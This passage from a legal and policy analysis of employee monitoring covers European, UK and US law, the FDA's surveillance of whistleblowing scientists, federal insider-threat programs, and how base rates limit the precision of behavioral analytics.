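At the hearing, a manager explained that the company had deliberately avoided talking to the employee because he might have changed his behavior once he knew. The court replied that this is exactly what an employer should want. That reasoning works for short hours but would work poorly for theft, because a thief who is warned can destroy the evidence or copy everything that night. The ruling is therefore a weak argument against covertly investigating a suspected leak.

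On December 12, 2025, the Dutch District Court of North Holland considered the case of an employee who had threatened to leak company data. A colleague had also reported him for possible misuse of IT systems. According to Law & More, the court found that the employer had a concrete and current reason to investigate his use of its systems and was not on a fishing expedition, and it let the employer rely on the findings to justify a summary dismissal. In March 2026, the Dutch Supreme Court held that judges who rely on digital evidence such as camera footage must make sure that the employee has been able to see it and comment on it.

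### Keystrokes and data security

An employer has a stronger reason to monitor workers if it wants to protect customer data rather than count hours, but that does not make every tool acceptable. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's national data protection authorities until 2018, addressed this in *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (WP 249). It recognized that remote work creates risks because a home computer lacks the physical protection of an office, and an outsider who gets into it may reach the employer's files. Some employers respond with software that logs keystrokes and mouse movements, captures screens, records which applications people use and turns on webcams.

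The Working Party called such processing disproportionate and said an employer relying on its legitimate interests was "very unlikely to have a legal ground" for recording keystrokes and mouse movements. The opinion is not binding, and "very unlikely" leaves room for exceptional cases, such as those involving the specific suspicion that the German court required. But it is persuasive about routine monitoring, because an access log shows the copying of a customer database more directly, and a keystroke log gathers everyone's passwords in one place where an intruder could find them.

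The opinion also describes security tools that employers can use. One example is an appliance that decrypts employees' web traffic to look for malicious content. The Working Party accepted this aim but not the recording of everything staff do online. It suggested that the appliance could block suspicious traffic and let the user ask for a review. If some logging proved strictly necessary, the appliance could store data only after detecting an incident. Employers could also provide a separate, unmonitored connection for private use.

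The Working Party also discussed data loss prevention software, which scans outgoing email for confidential material. It wanted staff to know the software's rules for flagging messages, and senders to get a warning before a flagged message goes out so that they could cancel it. These measures would stop most accidental leaks without an investigation. They would do less against a deliberate thief, who could use the rules to disguise a file and the warning to learn that the disguise had failed.

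The court in the German keylogger case took a similar view. It rejected total recording but said that employers may carry out less intrusive checks without suspecting anyone, particularly open checks that follow general criteria and do not single anyone out. For example, employers could store browser histories temporarily and spot-check them occasionally.

Behavioral analytics only partly fits these models. An employer can use it openly, apply the same criteria to everyone and not examine the content of messages. But its baseline consists of records of ordinary activity, and neither the Working Party nor the German court settled how much of this data an employer may keep.

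### The British approach

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the ICO's fullest account of how that law applies to monitoring at work is still its guidance of October 2023. The guidance treats keystroke logging as likely to be high-risk but does not forbid it. The employer must first complete a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of why the monitoring is necessary, what harm it might do and how to reduce that harm. The ICO expects employers to seek the views of workers or their representatives during the assessment, unless they have a good reason not to. It also warns that workers reasonably expect more privacy at home than in an office.

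An impact assessment depends on the employer's honesty about the alternatives, which the ICO sometimes checks. In February 2024, it ordered Serco Leisure and several associated trusts to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 workers at 38 leisure centers. The employer said that manual sign-in sheets and cards were open to abuse. The ICO replied that the employer had not shown why it needed biometric data when cards or fobs were available, and had not offered staff a clear way to opt out.

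Parliament has since changed some of the law behind the guidance, so the ICO put the guidance under review. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", which includes detecting, investigating and preventing crime. An organization that relies on one of these interests still has to show that the processing is necessary, but no longer has to weigh that interest against those of the people affected. For an employer looking for data theft, this could remove the fourth step of the proportionality test from data protection law, though human rights law still requires a similar step when a public authority does the monitoring.

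The Act also loosened the restrictions on decisions made entirely by software. Previously, an employer could let a program dock a worker's pay without human involvement only on a few narrow grounds. Now an employer can generally do so if it tells the worker, lets them object and provides human review on request. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records. A worker could still object that an inactivity score like the French company's is inaccurate, but might have to do so after losing the money.

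### The ban on inferring emotions

The EU's AI Act bans one kind of monitoring outright instead of weighing interests. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has prohibited using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, and selling systems for that purpose, except for "medical or safety reasons". Companies that breach the ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover. The preamble bases the ban on the weak scientific basis for such systems, since people express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations, and on workers' limited power to resist.

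The ban is narrower than its wording suggests. In *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind courts, the European Commission interprets it as covering only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or characteristic behavior. This includes faces, voices, posture and typing rhythm, but not the meaning of what a person writes. A call center may not use voice analysis to tell whether its agents are angry, but the ban does not stop it from analyzing customers' voices for anger. Tiredness and pain count as physical states rather than emotions, so the ban does not cover a system that warns a truck driver who is about to fall asleep.

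The Commission also interprets the exceptions narrowly. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not protecting property against theft or fraud. General monitoring of stress levels does not qualify either, even if the employer says it wants to prevent burnout.

This has an odd result for insider-threat software. A company may not use AI to infer from the rhythm of an employee's typing that she is resentful and might therefore steal something. The ban does not apply if the company uses AI to infer the same thing from the words of her emails, even though reading them probably reveals more about her. The employer would still have to justify reading the emails under the GDPR and the *Bărbulescu* factors, and a suspicion based on a guess about her mood would be a weak reason.

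## City of Ontario v. Quon and the American reliance on notice

In the United States, an employer that wants to monitor its staff's communications mostly needs to warn them first. No general federal law requires it to have a legal basis or pass a proportionality test, as European law does. The Supreme Court has also not settled how much privacy employees can expect on their employer's equipment. It avoided the question in *City of Ontario, California, et al. v. Quon et al* (2010), a case about a police sergeant's text messages.

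### The sergeant's pager

In October 2001, the city of Ontario, California, acquired 20 pagers that could send and receive texts. It gave them to members of its police SWAT team to help the team respond to emergencies. The provider, Arch Wireless, gave each pager a monthly allowance of characters and charged extra for anything above it.

Sergeant Jeff Quon had signed the city's computer policy in March 2000. Under it, the city could monitor email and internet use "with or without notice", and users were to expect no privacy. The policy did not cover text messages, which went through Arch Wireless's computers rather than the city's. At a staff meeting in April 2002, Lieutenant Steven Duke, who was responsible for the Arch Wireless contract, told officers that the city would treat texts as email and could audit them. The police chief, Lloyd Scharf, put this in a memo.

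Duke then made the policy less clear. When Quon first exceeded his allowance, Duke repeated that the city could audit texts, but said he did not intend to check whether the extra ones were about work and that Quon could pay the fee instead. Quon paid, then went over the limit three or four more times and paid each time. By October, Duke was "tired of being a bill collector". Scharf wanted to know whether the limit was too low for police work or whether officers were sending personal messages, so he had Duke get transcripts of Quon's and one other employee's texts from August and September.

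Many of Quon's messages were personal, and some were sexually explicit. Scharf read them and referred the matter to internal affairs, where an investigator excluded the messages Quon had sent off duty. In August, Quon sent or received 456 messages during work hours, of which at most 57 concerned work. On an average workday he sent or received 28, three of them about police business. The investigator concluded that Quon had broken department rules, and the department allegedly disciplined him. Quon sued, as did three people who had exchanged messages with him: his estranged wife, a police employee with whom he was romantically involved, and another SWAT officer.

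### Why the search was reasonable

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, including when it acts as an employer. In *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), which concerned a search of a doctor's office at a state hospital, the justices disagreed about how to apply it. Four would first ask whether the workplace, given its "operational realities", left the employee any reasonable expectation of privacy. If it did, the search had to be justified at its start, use methods related to its purpose and not be excessively intrusive. Justice Antonin Scalia would have skipped the first question and allowed searches that are normal in private companies.

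The trial judge in Quon's case thought the audit was unconstitutional if Scharf meant to catch Quon wasting time, but not if he meant to test the character limit. A jury decided that he had been testing the limit. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that purpose but thought Scharf had gone too far. In its view, he could have warned Quon that he would review the next month's messages, or asked him to black out personal messages before the audit.

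All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the city. Writing for the Court, Justice Anthony Kennedy assumed for the sake of argument that Quon had a reasonable expectation of privacy, but held that the search was reasonable anyway. The city needed to know whether officers were paying for police messages themselves. It had requested only two months of texts, and the investigator had removed those sent off duty. Quon also knew that the city could audit his messages and that police work attracts legal scrutiny, so any expectation of privacy he had was limited.

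Two of these points are weaker than they look. Duke, Scharf and Quon's supervisor had reviewed the transcripts before anyone removed the off-duty messages, so the removal kept those messages only from the last reader. Kennedy wrote that Quon had "received no assurances of privacy", although Duke had told him that paying the fee would make an audit unnecessary. The Court did not decide whether a lieutenant could bind the city with such a promise.

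The Court also rejected the Ninth Circuit's reliance on less intrusive alternatives, because judges looking back can "almost always imagine some alternative means". This is the clearest break with the European approach, where courts consider whether a less intrusive method was available as a step in the test. The Court's objection has some force against the Ninth Circuit's suggestions, since a warning about future messages would not have explained the August bill, and asking Quon to redact the messages himself meant trusting him. But Lord Reed's version of the test already addresses the objection, because it counts only alternatives that would not unacceptably compromise the aim. A list of the numbers Quon texted might have met that condition.

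In a part of the opinion that Scalia refused to join, Kennedy explained why the Court would not settle what privacy employees can expect. Texting had become so common that some people might consider it essential to self-expression, which would strengthen their claim. On the other hand, phones had become cheap enough for people to buy their own. Kennedy added that employers' policies "will of course shape" what their employees can reasonably expect, especially when employers communicate them clearly. An employer can therefore do a great deal to lower the standard by which a court will later judge it. The European judges in *Bărbulescu* refused to let an employer's rules have that effect.

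### Private employers and the federal statutes

The Fourth Amendment binds only the government, so a private company that read a salesman's texts would not have faced even this test. The main federal law limiting such a company is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. One part, usually called the Wiretap Act, prohibits intercepting communications in transit. Another, the Stored Communications Act, prohibits unauthorized access to messages a service is storing.

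The Wiretap Act and the Stored Communications Act both have exceptions that suit employers. Under the Wiretap Act, one party's consent makes an interception lawful unless the person intercepting intends to commit a crime or a civil wrong. A provider of a communications service may also intercept messages when necessary to run the service or protect its own rights or property. The Stored Communications Act exempts access that the provider authorizes, and a company that runs its own email server is a provider. In *Fraser v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2003), a federal appeals court let an insurer search an agent's stored email for that reason.

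Ontario could not use this exception, because the texts were on Arch Wireless's servers. The Ninth Circuit held that Arch Wireless had violated the Stored Communications Act by giving the city the transcripts, even though the city was the subscriber. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling and held only that a violation by Arch Wireless would not make the city's search unreasonable. An employer that uses an outside messaging service therefore has another reason to get its employees' consent.

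### How a click becomes consent

An employee at an insurance company turns on her work laptop and sees a banner saying that the company monitors the system and that by using it she consents. The only button is "OK", and she clicks it. That click weakens any later claim that she expected privacy, and it can serve as one party's consent under the Wiretap Act. Her brother, who writes to her at lunch, hasn't agreed to any monitoring, but federal law does not require his consent. California and some other states, however, require everyone in a confidential conversation to consent.

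Courts sometimes read such consent narrowly. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a saleswoman knew that her employer monitored sales calls, but her supervisor also listened to a personal call about a job interview elsewhere. A federal appeals court held that her consent to the monitoring of sales calls let the company listen to a personal call only long enough to find out what kind of call it was. An employer can reduce this risk by writing a broader policy. The law firm Epstein Becker Green, in *Monitoring Employee Email or Other Electronic Usage*, notes that some employers give notice to limit employees' claims to privacy. Federal agencies use similar banners in their insider-threat programs.

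A European regulator would rarely accept an employee's click on a monitoring warning as consent. American law gives the warning more weight, and the more broadly it is worded, the more it helps the employer.

### New York requires a warning and Maine adds limits

Some states require this warning by law. Connecticut and Delaware already did when the Supreme Court decided *Quon*. New York followed with a law signed in November 2021, whose text appears in New York State's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 52-C*2*. Maine's legislature passed its law in 2025, and it became law without the governor's signature on January 11, 2026, according to the Maine Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026). It took effect on July 29. The Maine Department of Labor's *Maine State Labor Standards* (2026) and the law firm Verrill's *What Maine's New Employer Surveillance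 Law Means for Maine Employers* (2026) quote the main provisions of the statute, section 620-A of the state's labor title.

| | New York | Maine |
|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Private | Private and public |
| Monitoring covered | Phone, email and internet use | Electronic monitoring in general, except security cameras and GPS in the employer's vehicles |
| Notice | In writing on hiring, acknowledged by the employee, and posted at work | Before monitoring starts, during the job interview, and in writing every year |
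| Forbidden even with notice | Nothing | Audio or video monitoring in an employee's home or car, unless the job requires it; putting monitoring apps on an employee's own device against their wishes |
| Penalty | Up to $500, then $1,000, then $3,000 for each later offense | $100 to $500 per violation |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Department of Labor |

New York law requires employers to warn staff that the company may monitor any of their calls, emails and internet use, at any time and by "any lawful means". Employers do not have to name the software, explain its purpose or say how long they keep the data. Because the law has no exception for investigations, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine recommended in *New York Employers Must Notify Employees of Monitoring or Interception of Email* (2021) that employers notify everyone, even if they do not plan regular monitoring. That is sensible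 advice for an employer, but a worker who gets this notice cannot tell whether her company reads all of her emails or none of them.

New York exempts processes that manage the volume or type of traffic only to maintain or protect a computer system, as long as they do not target a particular person's communications. A spam filter should qualify. Behavioral analytics that tracks internet use probably would not, because it compares each person with their own past activity.

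Maine's law, by contrast, exempts cameras used for "security or safety purposes," so it would not require a supermarket to warn cashiers about hidden cameras like those in *López Ribalda*. The exemption does not cover software that records logins on a company laptop.

The restrictions on monitoring at home are also narrower than they appear. An employer can still log keystrokes on a company laptop in someone's kitchen, because keylogging is neither audio nor video. It can also use a webcam if the job's duties require it, and the employer usually defines those duties. The law firm Littler, in *Maine Joins Three Northeastern States Regulating Workplace Electronic Monitoring*, calls the restrictions "limited" in practice. Workers' right to refuse an app on their own phones is more substantial. According to *Maine Employer Surveillance* (2026), a poster from the state's labor department, employers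 cannot dismiss or otherwise penalize workers for asserting their rights under the law. Verrill suggests that employers issue company devices where they need monitoring, which seems good for both sides.

Enforcement may be the law's weakest part. Fisher Phillips' *Workplace Surveillance Bill Clears Maine Legislature* explains that the original proposal let workers sue, but a committee removed that right. According to the fiscal note to the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate Employer Surveillance to Protect Workers* (2025), the labor department must enforce the law within its existing resources. A $500 fine would hardly trouble most companies, though Verrill warns that the state might count violations per employee or per tool.

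A failed 2023 bill in the Maine Legislature came closer to requiring proportionality. It would have required employers to use the "least invasive means", monitor as few employees and collect as little data as possible.

### The labor board's proposed presumption

Federal labor law is another source of limits on monitoring. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who organize or act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union, and it has long barred employers from spying on such activity. In October 2022, Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), proposed extending that ban to monitoring that does not target organizing but may still deter it.

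According to Epstein Becker Green's *Following the Recent Regulatory Trends*, she urged the Board to presume a violation if an employer's practices, taken together, would tend to prevent "a reasonable employee" from engaging in protected activity. The employer could then respond that its monitoring was narrowly tailored to a legitimate need. Even if that need outweighed the employees' rights, she wanted the employer to disclose what technology it used, why, and what it did with the information, unless special circumstances justified secrecy.

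This would have brought American law much closer to the European test. Fisher Phillips' *NLRB General Counsel Announces Crack Down on Workplace Monitoring Practices* notes that the memo's examples included keyloggers, security cameras and webcam photos, and that the presumption could reach nearly any electronic monitoring. That breadth was a weakness, since an employer might have had to defend an ordinary access log. But the memo set out only what the Board's chief prosecutor would argue, and did not bind the Board.

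Her successor, acting general counsel William Cowen, withdrew it on February 14, 2025, along with other memos. In the NLRB's *GC 25-05 Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda*, he blamed an unsustainable backlog and wrote that "if we attempt to accomplish everything, we risk accomplishing nothing." The withdrawal did not change the law, as Kilpatrick Townsend's *Reshaping Federal Labor Policy* explains, but it suggested that the agency would stop bringing cases on the withdrawn theories. An employer still may not use its email logs to find out who is organizing a union.

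### California's new bans

With little federal action, new rules now come mainly from the states. *AI Is Turbocharging Bosses' Efforts to Spy on Their Workers* (Arria, 2026) describes legislatures "scrambling" to respond to AI surveillance of workers. By October 2026, California had gone further than Maine by enacting four laws on workplace automation, which *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) calls the first of their kind. According to *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings, Bathroom Snooping* (Tech Times UK, 2026), the new legislation limits automated firings, bans surveillance in restrooms and requires employers to disclose some layoffs caused by AI.

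Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026) reports that another measure in the package, AB 1883, bars employers from using AI surveillance tools that infer or predict a person's emotional state or collect data from the nervous system. Because the law covers tools that collect workers' communications, it may apply to software that infers resentment from the words of an email, which the EU's ban on emotion inference does not cover. It exempts industries subject to federal law or contracts, which could leave out some of the employers most worried about insiders.

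### What a warning can and cannot do

A notice rule has advantages. An employer can comply in an afternoon, and a worker who reads the notice can make her private calls on her own phone. Neither has to wait ten years, as Bărbulescu did, to learn whether a court thinks the employer struck the right balance. Notice can also prevent misconduct, as Bărbulescu said it would have in his case.

Employers also argue that they bought the laptop, pay for the network and suffer the loss if someone steals the customer list. Ownership justifies a lot of control over how people use the equipment, but is a weaker reason to read what they write on it. A landlord owns the apartment but may not open the tenant's mail. Ownership also supports Maine's rule on personal devices, because a worker who buys a phone should have a say over it, as a company does over a laptop it buys. But ownership does not protect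 people like Quon's wife, who had signed no policy. The Supreme Court never decided whether she had a separate claim, because her lawyers had argued only that a search that was unreasonable for Quon was unreasonable for her too.

Notice limits secrecy even when workers cannot refuse monitoring, so the main objection, that notice without a power to refuse limits nothing, is slightly too strong. Maine's interview rule also lets applicants learn of monitoring before they take a job, and those with other offers can refuse by going elsewhere. But this works only if employers differ in how they monitor and the notice is specific enough to show how. When every company gives the same broad warning, applicants cannot use the notices to compare employers.

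A right to opt out would not solve the problem for security monitoring, which cannot be optional. More specific notices would help, and the disclosures Abruzzo wanted are a reasonable model. But to limit what an employer collects, a law has to forbid some monitoring even when the employer gives notice, as Maine does for cameras in the home and California does for software that infers emotions.

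## The FDA scientists and US government insider-threat programs

In 2010, employees of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to click "OK" on a banner whenever they logged on to a work computer. The banner warned that the agency could monitor, record and read anything on its systems, and that users had "no right of privacy". That year the agency began recording the screens of scientists who had complained to Congress that it was approving unsafe medical devices. The banner was about as clear a notice as American law requires, but it did not settle whether an agency may read what its employees write to the people who oversee it.

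### A leak about a scanner

The scientists worked at the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health, which reviews medical devices before companies can sell them. In 2008 several of them told Congress that managers were pressing them to change their reviews, and in January 2009 nine wrote to President-elect Obama's transition team. Newspapers soon began quoting the center's internal documents. Companies give the center confidential business information for its reviews, and employees who disclose trade secrets can face prosecution.

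*Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014), by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the FDA's parent department, traces how the monitoring began. In October 2009 a reporter read parts of a confidential memo to officials at an FDA center. An audit of the center's document system showed that only Robert Smith, a medical officer, had opened the relevant files without a valid reason. In March 2010 *The New York Times* quoted Smith's internal objections to a General Electric scanning device, and on April 16 GE's lawyers complained. On April 22 a contractor remotely installed monitoring software on Smith's laptop.

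The inspector general considered the FDA's concern about leaks reasonable. Computer monitoring suited that concern less well, because the General Electric documents had already leaked and the software could record only what Smith did next. *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014), a report by House Oversight Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee staff, found that managers could not clearly explain this mismatch. The contractor's team leader partly explained it by saying that people usually send files out through personal webmail, which leaves few traces on a computer, so an investigator has to catch the next transfer. But the center could have audited its document system again to see who had opened the General Electric files. The inspector general found no sign that anyone had considered alternatives to computer monitoring.

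### What the software captured

The FDA used two programs. Spector took a screenshot every few seconds and logged every keystroke, including passwords. EnCase copied the contents of hard drives and of any personal thumb drive plugged into an FDA computer, and could recover deleted files.

A manager had written a one-page list of what to look for: colonography (the use of the General Electric device), the letter K followed by numbers (the center's label for device applications), and colleagues whose reports Smith was suspected of ghostwriting. Spector could not limit its recording to these subjects, so the contractor's staff looked through tens of thousands of screenshots by hand. They saw whatever Smith had seen, including emails with congressional staff and lawyers, and drafts of complaints to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), the independent federal agency that investigates retaliation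 against whistleblowers.

The HHS Office of Inspector General found no evidence that the FDA had set out to capture messages to Congress, or that anyone had opened the keystroke logs. The finding about the logs eases concern about the passwords, but the finding about Congress is less reassuring than it seems, because the contractor went on to classify the people in Smith's correspondence. Its interim report of June 3, 2010, sorted them into "primary", "secondary" and "ancillary" subjects, and the ancillary group included a member of Congress. By the end of June the FDA was monitoring four more scientists, partly because of their emails with Smith.

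Nobody told the reviewers to set protected messages aside. Ruth McKee, the manager who wrote the search terms, told congressional investigators, "I thought monitoring was fair game." Another manager cited the annual security training, which taught staff that the agency could monitor anything on a government computer.

The monitoring produced evidence that employees had emailed confidential information to a former colleague, but it never established who had leaked to the newspapers. In 2011 the center apologized in writing to several companies. The FDA had put Smith on leave in July 2010 and let his appointment expire. It also did not renew a second scientist's appointment, and it moved to dismiss two others, one of whom later got a temporary reappointment. The fifth scientist kept their job. Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges.

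In May 2012 a contractor printing the surveillance records put about 80,000 pages of them on a public website, where they stayed for six days. The pages included confidential FDA documents and the scientists' messages to Congress and to their lawyers, making this a much larger leak than the one the surveillance was meant to trace.

### Two reports and a lawsuit

The FDA had no policy on monitoring employees in 2010, and the inspector general found no evidence that managers had consulted a lawyer before they started. The only legal analysis on file was a draft written after the monitoring had begun. On April 23, the day after the contractor installed Spector, the FDA's criminal investigators warned that the suspected leaker was involved in whistleblower cases against the center.

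The two official reports disagree about how serious this was. The committee staff concluded that the surveillance was unlawful to the extent that it covered communications with Congress and OSC. The inspector general left that question to the courts and criticized the lack of planning. House Democrats cited his findings in defending the FDA, according to Associated Press' *Republicans blast FDA monitoring of whistleblowers* (2014). The staff's conclusion probably goes too far, because the Whistleblower Protection Act's ban on punishing an employee for a protected disclosure does not itself forbid an agency to see one. But an agency that has read a draft complaint against itself can easily punish the employee who wrote it and give another reason.

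The inspector general also concluded from *Quon*, which the Supreme Court decided two months after the monitoring began, that a prudent agency should make sure any search is justified at the start and limited in scope, even if a banner has removed all expectation of privacy.

Six current and former FDA staff sued, and in September 2014 a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case, *Hardy v. Hamburg*, without deciding whether the surveillance was lawful. He called the allegations "troubling" if true. He held that targeted surveillance in retaliation for whistleblowing counts as a "disciplinary or corrective action", so surveillance can be a form of reprisal even when nobody loses a job. Under the ruling, a federal employee must take a complaint about such surveillance to OSC and then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board before going to court, even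 if those agencies cannot provide all the relief the employee wants.

### From one laptop to every classified network

The FDA improvised its monitoring to protect unclassified business information. Eighteen months after that monitoring began, the government required monitoring at agencies that handle classified information. SecurityWeek's *U.S. Government Publishes New Insider Threat Program Maturity Framework* connects the policy to Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst who sent hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. Manning had authorized access to the networks that held them.

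President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011. It required each agency with access to classified information to set up an insider-threat program and created a task force to help. In November 2012 he issued the *National Insider Threat Policy* and 26 minimum standards. They cover officials and contractors, including people who do harm "unwittingly" as well as spies.

Under the standards, every agency must be able to monitor what users do on all its classified networks. Employees with security clearances must sign an agreement that the agency may monitor them on its unclassified networks too, and may use the results against them in criminal or administrative proceedings. A later directive, number 504 of the Committee on National Security Systems, spells out what user activity monitoring must be able to record:

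- keystrokes
- the full content of applications such as email and chat
- screen captures
- the movements of a file, even after someone renames it

This is close to what the FDA installed on Smith's laptop. According to the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), the directive applies to all classified systems and to unclassified systems that hold information about weapons or military operations. An agency must have these capabilities but does not have to use all of them on everyone all the time. The 2012 policy describes software with "triggers" that pick out unusual behavior.

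Suppose an analyst who works on trade with Europe starts opening files about a missile program on Sundays. The software alerts the agency's insider-threat office rather than her boss. The standards require the office's staff to be trained in counterintelligence, privacy law and the consequences of misusing records. They can look at her travel reports, polygraph results, building access records, disciplinary file and payroll. If they find that she has been reassigned, they close the matter and document it. If they find no explanation, they may refer the matter to security officials, the agency's inspector general or law enforcement. When classified information may have reached a foreign power, the law requires them to tell the FBI.

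The office therefore sees far more about the analyst than any single supervisor does. Pooling the records makes it easier to clear up a false alarm, but it also means that unusual activity on a single Sunday can lead the office to review her whole file.

### Continuous vetting

Some of that file comes from outside the agency. The government used to reinvestigate people with top secret clearances about every five years and those with secret clearances about every ten. Under continuous vetting, computers regularly check criminal, financial, terrorism and other records as long as a person holds a clearance. By late 2021, the Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders.

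The argument for these checks is that a person who was solvent and law-abiding at the last interview may have large gambling debts three years later, and a foreign intelligence service may notice before the employer does. But the checks also pick up debts from a divorce or an illness, and someone who loses a clearance over such debts will often lose their job as well.

Continuous vetting began as a way to decide who may keep a clearance. The National Insider Threat Task Force explains that an amended executive order now lets agencies also use material from background investigations in their insider-threat programs. That change might be permissible under the European rule of purpose limitation, because both uses help determine whether the government can trust someone with secrets. Using personnel records is harder to justify, since an employee who asks permission to take a second job does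 not expect the form to end up in a security file. The standards allow access to such forms "as may be necessary" to resolve a concern, and the agency decides what is necessary.

The consent of clearance holders deserves more weight than an office worker's click on a banner. They learn about the vetting before they take the job, the secrets they handle are real, and most other jobs come without such conditions. That argument gets weaker as the programs spread. The task force's guide suggests using the same practices to protect sensitive unclassified information, and some agencies already do. An FDA device reviewer could therefore come under a system designed for people who handle classified information.

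### The leaks that followed

Manning showed how much damage one person can do, and this remains the best argument for monitoring classified networks. Leaks since then are mixed evidence of whether monitoring works. The policy gave agencies 180 days, until May 2013, to set up their programs. That same month Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, flew to Hong Kong with a large collection of the agency's files. Many programs barely existed then, so his case is a poor test of them.

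Jack Teixeira, a young technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents with an online chat group for months before his arrest in April 2023. More than a decade after an executive order required agencies to set up insider-threat programs, the government learned of his leak only after the documents had spread online. The Air Force's inspector general found that people in his unit had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job, and that some of them deliberately failed to report all they knew. More recording would not have fixed that failure to report. Still, the programs may work better than their public failures suggest, because nobody can count the people who decided against copying a file because they knew about the monitoring.

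### Safeguards for whistleblowers

The trade analyst who opens missile files on a Sunday could be a spy, or she could be gathering evidence for an inspector general that a contractor has faked the missile's test results. The software would raise the same alert in both cases. She cannot avoid the alert by using a private computer, because classified evidence has to stay on the monitored network. If she took the evidence to a newspaper, the Whistleblower Protection Act would not protect her, because it does not cover public disclosures of classified information.

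The 2012 standards address this mainly through procedure. Agencies must consult their lawyers and their civil liberties and privacy officials, follow whistleblower law, and restrict monitoring data to people who need it. They must also arrange oversight reviews, but the agency head chooses the reviewers. The standards do not require agencies to keep messages to OSC, inspectors general or Congress out of the data, or to count how often monitoring captures them.

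OSC issued guidance in June 2012, after the FDA case became public. VanRoekel and Bershteyn (2012), in *Office of Special Counsel Memorandum on Agency Monitoring Policies*, sent it to agencies on behalf of the White House budget office. OSC called it "highly problematic" for an agency to design monitoring specifically to target disclosures to OSC and inspectors general. Congressional staff complained that the guidance left out disclosures to Congress. The word "specifically" leaves a bigger gap because, by the inspector general's account, the FDA had not designed its monitoring to target such messages. It had recorded everything, including those messages, and then read them.

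Special Counsel Henry Kerner updated the guidance in *Agency Monitoring Policies and Whistleblower Disclosures* (2018) and reminded agencies that federal employees have a duty to disclose waste, fraud and corruption. Before the update, the Project On Government Oversight had argued in *Insider Threat Programs Could Chill Whistleblowing, Agency Warns* that insider-threat programs were silencing potential whistleblowers. Six years after the first guidance, the Department of Energy still had posters that urged staff to report "insider threat indicators" without mentioning their right to report wrongdoing. OSC took them down around the time of the update, according to the group's *After Push from POGO, Whistleblower Watchdog Significantly Advances Whistleblower Protections*.

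There is little public evidence on whether the safeguards work. The task force has assessed more than 97 departments and agencies, but it checks whether they have implemented the 26 minimum standards. An agency could meet all of them while its analysts read complaints to an inspector general. In 2014 the committee staff wanted Congress's auditors to find out whether agencies were following OSC's guidance. Such a study would be more useful if it also sampled closed alerts to see how many involved protected messages.

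The FDA's interim policy of September 2013 required written approval from one of three top officials and legal advice for monitoring, which had to be "narrowly tailored in time, scope, and degree". This satisfied the inspector general, but the committee staff objected that officials could still read protected messages once they had approval. The staff wanted the agency to filter those messages out.

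The staff's argument was stronger. Senior approval helps little when the complaint is about senior officials. Filtering emails by recipient would weaken security only slightly, because a thief cannot easily disguise a buyer as a congressional office. The filter would miss a draft captured in a screenshot, but a lawyer from outside the agency's management could review the images first and remove protected material.

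### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The formal rules have hardly changed. In 2026 the task force still named the 2011 order and the 2012 policy as its foundation (*NITTF Policy & Legal*), and the U.S. Office of Special Counsel still listed the 2018 memo among its *Policies*.

The bodies that enforce the safeguards have changed more. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed Hampton Dellinger, the head of OSC, and in March a federal appeals court let the dismissal take effect. The Merit Systems Protection Board lacked enough members to decide appeals for much of that year. Under *Hardy v. Hamburg*, federal employees who think their employer is watching them in retaliation must turn to these two agencies. If a president can remove the head of OSC at will, an employee whose complaint would embarrass the White House has less reason to trust OSC.

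The evidence that agencies have used AI to monitor their staff for disloyalty is much thinner. In April 2025 Reuters cited two unnamed people who said Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using AI to look for language hostile to Trump or Musk in staff communications. The agency said it was exploring AI to work more efficiently, but was not using it to make personnel decisions with Musk's team. The two people were describing what managers had been told, which does not establish that the system existed. If it did, it would fail the first step of a proportionality test, because finding out which civil servants dislike the president is not a security aim.

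## How often behavioral analytics finds a real insider

An employer can't justify as much intrusion if its monitoring seldom finds anyone. The FDA's monitoring, for example, never revealed who had leaked to the newspapers. One failure is weak evidence about monitoring in general, but detection is hard even with very accurate software because real insiders are so rare.

### Precision when insiders are rare

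Precision depends on the base rate b, the detection rate d (the share of insiders who trigger an alert) and the false-alarm rate f (the share of innocent people who do):

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, five of them malicious insiders. Its software detects 99 percent of insiders and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would correctly flag about five people and wrongly flag about 100, so just under 5 percent of those flagged would be insiders, a figure known as the software's precision. A manager who hears only the 99 percent figure may wrongly think a flagged employee is almost certainly guilty.

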